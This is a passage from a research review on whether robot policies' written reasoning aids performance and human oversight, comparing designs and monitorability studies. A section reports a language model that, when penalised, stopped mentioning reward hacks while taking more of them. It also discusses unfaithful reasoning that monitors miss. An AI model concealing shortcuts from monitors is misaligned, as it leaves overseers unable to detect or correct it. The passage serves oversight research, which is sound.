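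The fencing experts, who came to no harm from describing a clip, offer a hint of this, though only from a memory test.

Xie and Alanwar tested how a policy uses information introduced late in its training. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on the LIBERO-Goal tasks with a coloured square painted in the corner of every image. Each of the ten colours stood for one task, so the square alone identified it. After about 15,000 training steps, the policy still ignored the square. When the square and the instruction disagreed, it followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. The instruction already specified the task, so the network didn't need to learn the colours.

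If reasoning text behaves like the square, a policy that already moves well might learn to ignore text that engineers add later. The text would then do little harm to the movement, but correcting the text wouldn't change the movement either. This is a guess, since the square was visual and the fine-tuning adjusted only a small part of the network. In golfers, words that come after the skill is learned do seem to have an effect.

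### Are unfamiliar scenes like being a novice?

Novices can benefit from paying attention to a movement that experts perform better without doing so. Text helps robot policies most in unfamiliar scenes and helps little or not at all on standard tasks. These might seem to be the same pattern, with an unfamiliar scene making the robot a beginner.

The reasons are probably different for novices and robots. A novice hasn't yet learned the movement. *Typing expertise in a large student population* describes the usual view that novice typists depend on working memory all the way from planning a word to striking the keys, while experts leave the keystrokes to the inner loop. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen is more like an experienced golfer on an unfamiliar green. It can already grasp, but it may not be able to identify which object to grasp, which was one of the main problems in Chen's tests on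 a real arm.

A policy early in its training would more closely resemble a novice. If the parallel holds, text should help a lot after a few hundred demonstrations, less after a few thousand, and eventually make performance worse. Researchers could test this by saving copies of a policy at different stages of training and comparing each with a policy trained without text.

The other half of the human pattern, in which attention harms a well-practised movement, is mostly missing in robots. In *TacitVLA*, the benefit of visible text disappeared on the standard tasks but didn't turn into a clear loss. High scores leave little room for a benefit, but they can't explain the lack of a clear loss, because a policy that nearly always succeeds can still get much worse. The main exception is π0-FAST, which did show a loss on the Goal tasks.

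Language models show something like the human pattern, but the accumulation of errors can explain it. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites research in which the best length for a chain of reasoning gets shorter as models become more capable. If each written step has a 2% chance of introducing an error that the model never corrects, a chain of 10 steps is free of errors 82% of the time and a chain of 40 steps only 45% of the time. A more capable model can solve the same problem in fewer steps, so extra steps mostly add chances for error. Its best reasoning would therefore be shorter, as an expert's thoughts about technique often are, even if it had no automatic routine that words could interrupt.

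## What does an overseer gain from the text, and which designs keep it without loss of control?

Written reasoning slows a robot down, and much of the improvement in success comes from training on it, which remains when the robot writes nothing. An engineer who cared only about performance would often switch the writing off. The main reason to keep it is that somebody can read it and perhaps prevent a mistake. Researchers have studied that benefit far more in language models than in robots.

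### Reading a language model's reasoning

Korbak and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a language model about to cheat on a task often writes about it first, and that a monitor, either a person or a second model, can find the passage. They gave two reasons to expect this. Some problems take more steps than a network can complete in one pass, so the model has to use its own text as working memory. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. But Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity for oversight fragile, because developers could destroy it by rewarding reasoning that looks good or by building models that reason in internal numbers instead of words.

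In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues (2025) set out to measure monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict or detect a system's behaviour from its written reasoning. In their tests, monitors that read the reasoning generally detected more than monitors that saw only what the model did. Robots need the same comparison, because anyone nearby can watch an arm move, and the robot's text is worth reading only if it adds something to what they can see.

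Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, give an example of faithful text that is not easy to monitor and an example of unfaithful text that a monitor can use.

In one study, language models looked for security flaws in code. In one of them, DeepSeek-14B, the researchers found an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw. Removing the signal changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random changes of the same kind. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the computation. Three other models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. Although they had the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, they chose the right label only 42% of the time, less than the 53% they would have scored by always answering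 "correct".

The other study used factual questions, some with a hint about what an authority believed. A monitor could detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing. Seven kinds of analysis also failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour, which left the faithfulness of the text unverified.

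A robot study could make the same mistake. A monitor that sees the gripper close on the cup and also reads "the gripper is closing on the cup" will score well, but it would also score well without the text.

### Most movements don't need words

Li and colleagues also describe Emmons and colleagues' distinction between reasoning that a model uses to compute its answer and reasoning that only rationalizes an answer. If a model can't solve a problem without writing, it has to put the intermediate results somewhere in the text or it will fail. If it can solve the problem without writing, the text can be incomplete or false and the model will perform just as well. The case for monitoring is therefore strongest for tasks that the model can't do silently.

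Most robot movements that researchers have tested don't depend on the text. DeepThinkVLA did as well on familiar tasks with its text removed, and the policy in *TacitVLA* that never learned to write text nearly always succeeded on standard LIBERO.

Counting is the clearest exception. In the Press Button task, the number of presses so far exists only in the robot's written ledger. The ledger was correct in 99.7% of episodes, so an overseer could have relied on it for the count. Yet the robot completed the task only about 74% of the time, so in roughly a quarter of episodes the ledger was correct but the robot failed. Part of this gap may arise because each entry names the step the robot attempted, so a press that missed the button could still be recorded as a press.

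Whether a robot needs text also depends on what other memory it has. On a different set of counting tasks, all the policies in *TacitVLA* had a visual memory of selected earlier frames. Among policies trained only on those tasks, the one with no ledger still succeeded 79.0% of the time, compared with 86.7% and 89.5% for the two with one. A better visual memory might make the ledger unnecessary, and the overseer could then no longer be sure that the robot depends on it.

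Oversight is more promising for long plans than for grasps. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives the example of packing a suitcase for London. A planning model uses the itinerary and weather forecast to choose suitable clothes, then tells the robot, for example, to pack the rain jacket. A person can check that choice by reading a few words, and the robot can't easily make it from a camera image.

Even text that a model needs may not be a valid account. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models only on valid solutions to artificial maths problems, in which a program can check every step. On problems like those in training, correct answers nearly always came with valid steps. But on the hardest problems, which needed more steps than any in training, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid steps. More than half of these invalid solutions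 had correct form and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, so a casual reader would probably have accepted them.

The researchers also trained models on damaged solutions. When they shuffled some of the words, the model's accuracy stayed about the same, even on the harder problems, but none of its written solutions passed the check. When they swapped solutions between unrelated problems, the model still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, mostly because it could solve the short ones. These experiments don't measure faithfulness, and the models were tiny by current standards, but they show that a model can imitate the look of a derivation. Robot policies also learn their text by imitation, and that text may be least reliable in unfamiliar scenes, where an overseer most needs it.

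### What happened when Google penalized the words

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training accident at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking reached a language model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Reward hacking means taking a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

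During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less often.

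Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that shortcuts increased by the same 26% as their signs did. The shortcuts it didn't mention would then have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked shortcuts by searching for suspicious words would have concluded that they had fallen by more than half.

A robot developer could easily set up the same kind of penalty. For example, training might penalize a robot whenever its text mentions passing close to a person's hand. The robot can avoid the penalty by keeping its arm away from the hand or by leaving out the sentence. If the movement doesn't depend on the sentence, the robot can leave it out without moving any differently, and the developer ends up with the same near misses but fewer mentions of them in the log.

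Robot developers can directly measure the distance between the gripper and the hand and penalize that instead of the text. This is harder with a language model, since a program it writes may pass every test and still contain a shortcut nobody anticipated.

Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving policy when its text agreed with its movement. This kind of reward penalizes a mismatch instead of the admission of a bad movement, so an accurate account can still earn it. But a policy could also earn it with text so vague that almost any path would fit. A checker should therefore require specific claims, such as which object the robot will touch and on which side it will pass a person.

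Google's result doesn't transfer directly to robots. Its language model tended to mention shortcuts, and the penalty made it do so less. Many robot policies are first trained to imitate tidy explanations that another AI model wrote after the fact, so they may never have tended to mention shortcuts. No robot experiment seems to have tested the effect of a penalty on the text.

### Where engineers can put the text

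In the usual design, the robot writes text before every action chunk. The overseer gets an account of each movement before it starts, but every chunk is delayed by the full time the writing takes.

#### Writing while the robot moves

*TacitVLA* hides the current text from the action expert, so the robot can write while it moves. On tasks that need a ledger, the latency is

T_action + max(0, T_reason − T_exec),

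so the robot waits only if writing (T_reason) takes longer than moving (T_exec). In the memory tasks, writing took at most 23% of the available time, so it never had to wait.

*TacitVLA* suggests that its policy, which writes nothing when deployed on LIBERO and in driving, could still write text for people to read, but leaves this to future work. On LIBERO, writing the paragraph takes about 345 milliseconds and each chunk of actions lasts 250, so a robot that finished a paragraph for every chunk would fall about 95 milliseconds behind each time. Engineers could shorten the text or have the robot write for every second chunk.

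The overseer would then read about a movement that had already begun, so correcting the text could change only later movements, and only if the policy takes the ledger as input when generating them. *TacitVLA*'s main experiments compare policies with and without a ledger, but no person corrects the ledger in them.

#### A slow planner and a fast controller

*Guide, Think, Act* (Ling, Lian and colleagues, 2026) splits the policy in two. A vision-language model writes the subtasks, the target's location and a rough path for the gripper. A smaller action head runs more often, using fresh camera images and the most recent reasoning. The robot should therefore not have to wait for new text before each movement, although the published results measure success rates, not delays.

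A user can also mark a point, box or path on the camera image, and the model reasons with that mark as an extra input. The table shows the robot's success rate, in percent, when words alone didn't identify the target well.

| Help from the user | Unfamiliar objects | Similar objects nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed instruction only | 27.8 | 37.5 |
| A point on the target | 40.9 | 54.2 |
| A box around the target | 56.9 | 43.7 |

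Marking a point helped most when similar objects were close together, perhaps because a box can include part of a neighbouring object. Drawing a path made little difference on a separate set of tasks, raising success from 27.8% to 30.5%. The marks in these batch tests were based on exact object positions from the simulator, so real users would probably do somewhat worse.

These results show that a person can steer the robot, but they don't show that the correction works through the written words. The action head reads the network's internal state for the words, and the user's mark can affect that state even if the words stay the same. Testing whether the words have this effect would require editing the text without adding a mark.

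The policy also did better with fixed headings. On four simulated tasks, it succeeded 81.2% of the time when it wrote under the three headings and 65.6% when it wrote freely. Removing the part about the target's location lowered success by 14.5 points, while removing the path lowered it by only 3.1. The same format helps an overseer, since a program can check a named target and its coordinates more easily than a paragraph.

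#### A separate agent that watches the robot

*RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves all the reasoning to a large general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5.5 in most tests, which monitors a fast robot policy that writes no text. The larger model checks on the robot after each of the first three action chunks and then after every fourth chunk. If the robot is doing the wrong task, the model rewrites the instruction. If the movement is off, it sends a correction such as "push right, slightly".

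The researchers tested the corrections by secretly adding a constant error to every movement command, which pushed the arm off course. The policy alone then succeeded 9% of the time. When the agent's advice was simply added to the policy's instruction, success fell to zero. The policy reacted to the presence of the extra text but not its meaning, and it moved the same way when the advice was reversed.

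So they taught the policy to use the advice by pairing the same scene with different advice and a different movement to match. The policy could learn the right movement only by reading the words. After this training, it succeeded 87% of the time, and opposite advice made it move the opposite way. This is some of the best evidence that an engineer can make text control the details of a movement.

Success depended on which parts of the policy received the advice. Under the constant error, the success rate was 2% when the advice went to both the part that predicts how the scene will unfold and the part that produces the movement. It was 22% when only the movement part received the advice, before the researchers added the paired examples and other improvements.

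Correcting the goal also took more than changing the instruction. When a user changed the task after three chunks, the policy completed the new task only 7% of the time, because it hadn't been trained to start tasks from the positions it was in. When the agent had the robot retrace its movements with an open gripper before trying again, success rose to 91%. An overseer who spots an error in the text may need the same kind of reset, which works for a misplaced carton of milk but can't undo a spill.

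The agent slowed the robot, which stood still for about eight seconds during each call. A successful attempt took a median of 55 seconds with the agent and 11 with the policy alone, although the policy alone rarely succeeded. When there was no error to correct, adding the agent lowered the success rate from 96% to 89%, partly because of false alarms. All the tests took place in simulation.

The researchers also let agents control the arm directly by writing code. The text then completely determines the movement, which gives an overseer the most influence possible. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 78% of the time under the constant error, but a success took 2.1 minutes.

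#### Compressed reasoning and visual evidence

*Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) replaces about 250 tokens of text with six internal vectors, lists of numbers that people can't read. This cut latency by 89.3% compared with a version of ThinkAct, an earlier reasoning policy, that has more than twice as many parameters. The new policy was also seven times faster than a version of ThinkAct the same size. On ten simulated two-armed tasks, it succeeded 65.7% of the time, compared with 62.4% for ThinkAct.

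A small language model, the verbalizer, can turn the vectors into sentences if someone wants to read them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that its descriptions are sometimes plausible but inaccurate, and note that these errors don't affect the robot's actions. That is reassuring for control but not for oversight, because the robot would act the same way whether its explanation was right or wrong.

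The verbalizer's training adds to the problem. For each example, a teacher model that still reasoned in text wrote several chains of reasoning, and the verbalizer was trained to reproduce only the one with the highest reward. It was never trained to describe bad reasoning as bad, so if the vectors contained a poor plan, it might well describe a good one instead. This is a guess from the training procedure, but anyone who wanted to use the sentences for oversight would need to check it.

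Gao and colleagues use visual evidence, such as an object's location, in place of words. On BridgeData V2, their policy succeeded 89.5% of the time, compared with 85.1% for a policy that wrote its reasoning. They also tested the same policy with its evidence given as text. Averaged over several sets of tasks, the text version succeeded 87.2% of the time and took 1.43 seconds per step, while the visual version succeeded 90.1% of the time and took 0.40 seconds per step.

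An overseer can see which kinds of evidence the policy selected at each step. Gao and colleagues score how well this record matches labels for the evidence that should matter. Their method gets 0.84, compared with 0.39 for evidence given as text. But they designed the labels around their own kinds of evidence, so the score favours their method. The record also contains no plan, so it may show that the robot is using the location of a drawer handle, but not whether it is going to open or close the drawer.

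#### The designs compared

The figures come from different tests and different computers, so only the comparisons within a cell are meaningful.

| Design | Delay | Success | What a person can read | Does an edit change the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text before every chunk | 495 ms; 147 ms without text | 73.5% on LIBERO-Plus; 67.6% without reasoning training | the scene and next step, before the movement | object names can; claims about the gripper hardly do |
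| Text during the movement | 147 ms if the text doesn't hold up the next chunk | 72.9% on LIBERO-Plus; 67.6% without reasoning training | the same, once the movement has begun | not the current movement; perhaps later ones, through a ledger |
| Slow planner, fast controller | no figures | 56.9% with a user's box; 27.8% without (unfamiliar objects) | subtasks, target and rough path, possibly out of date | a mark on the image does; edited words are untested |
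| Separate agent above a policy | about 8 s per call, with the robot still | 87% with a constant error; 9% without the agent | the agent's diagnosis and advice | yes, after special training |
| Compressed reasoning | about one-seventh of that for long text | 65.7%; 62.4% with long text | an optional description, sometimes wrong | no, the words never reach the action |
| Visual evidence | 0.37 s; 8.4 s with long text | 89.5%; 85.1% with long text | which evidence the policy used, but no plan | removing evidence lowers success; redirecting the arm is untested |

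### Can a report be useful if the movement doesn't depend on it?

Taking the text off the action path solves the delay problem, but it also means the text cannot be the reason for the movement, even if the two match. The movement then comes from p(A | o) instead of p(A | o, r), so the robot would have made the same movement with any other text.

Leaving the text on the path to action allows the words to affect what the robot does but doesn't ensure that they will. ORION's driving responded to its text but not to the text's meaning, and corrections mostly didn't change what DeepThinkVLA's gripper did. Only an editing test or special training, as in *RoboThink*, can establish that the words matter.

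Text that doesn't influence a robot's actions can still help an overseer if it predicts them, just as a barometer helps sailors without causing storms. If a report reliably predicts which object the robot will pick up, a person can press the stop button in time, however the report was produced. Monitorability is enough for this purpose. But changing the text wouldn't change the robot's actions, so the overseer needs another way to steer it, such as a new instruction or a mark on the image.

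Text helps an overseer decide when to stop a robot only if it arrives early enough to act on, adds something to what the overseer can already see, and stays accurate when the robot is about to fail. Text written during a movement tends to arrive too late. If a chunk of movement lasts a quarter of a second, nobody can read a paragraph and react before it ends. A second program might be able to, or the text could describe the next several seconds instead of the current chunk.

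Some tests have checked whether a policy's text matches its actions, with mixed results. AutoVLA's text usually indicated correctly whether the car would go left or right, while Alpamayo 1.5's was no better than chance, and DeepThinkVLA's statements about grasping seldom matched what its fingers did next. In all three policies, the part that produced the movement had access to the text. Such a test is even more necessary when that part has no access to the text, and *TacitVLA* doesn't provide one.

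*Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that people can read a robot's planned actions in its text and predict its next steps, and that this improves trust and safety. It supports this with examples but doesn't count how often the predictions were right. A proper test would show some observers only video of the robot and others the same video with the text, pause it before the robot acts, and ask what the robot will do and whether it will succeed. To support the claim, the observers with the text would have to predict more accurately, especially before failures.

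The text may mislead an overseer in unfamiliar conditions. With noisy images, hiding the text from the action expert in *TacitVLA* raised success, possibly because the text was wrong. If so, hiding the text protected the robot from the error, but a person reading it would still have been misled. The overseer might stop a robot that was doing fine or, worse, believe that a blocked path was clear.

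The available results support using different kinds of text for different decisions. A robot could write its goal and target object before it starts a task, when a short wait does little harm and a correction can still change what it does. It could then move without waiting for more text, keep a log in the background, and write again when the goal changes or something goes wrong. Correcting the movement itself would need a trained channel like the one in *RoboThink*. Each part has some support, but no experiment has tested them together, and the arrangement would be a poor fit for a robot that has to choose a new target several times a second.

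### Does anyone require readable reasoning?

No law, technical standard or developer's policy appears to require robots to reason in readable text. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* presents it as a benefit, not a condition for using the robot. Dragan and Popa use the training accident to explain why Google avoids penalizing what its models write in their reasoning, but that training choice doesn't oblige a robot to write anything. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, allow human oversight and be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. It doesn't require explanations in words, so a manufacturer could probably try to comply with recorded commands, sensor data and a stop button.
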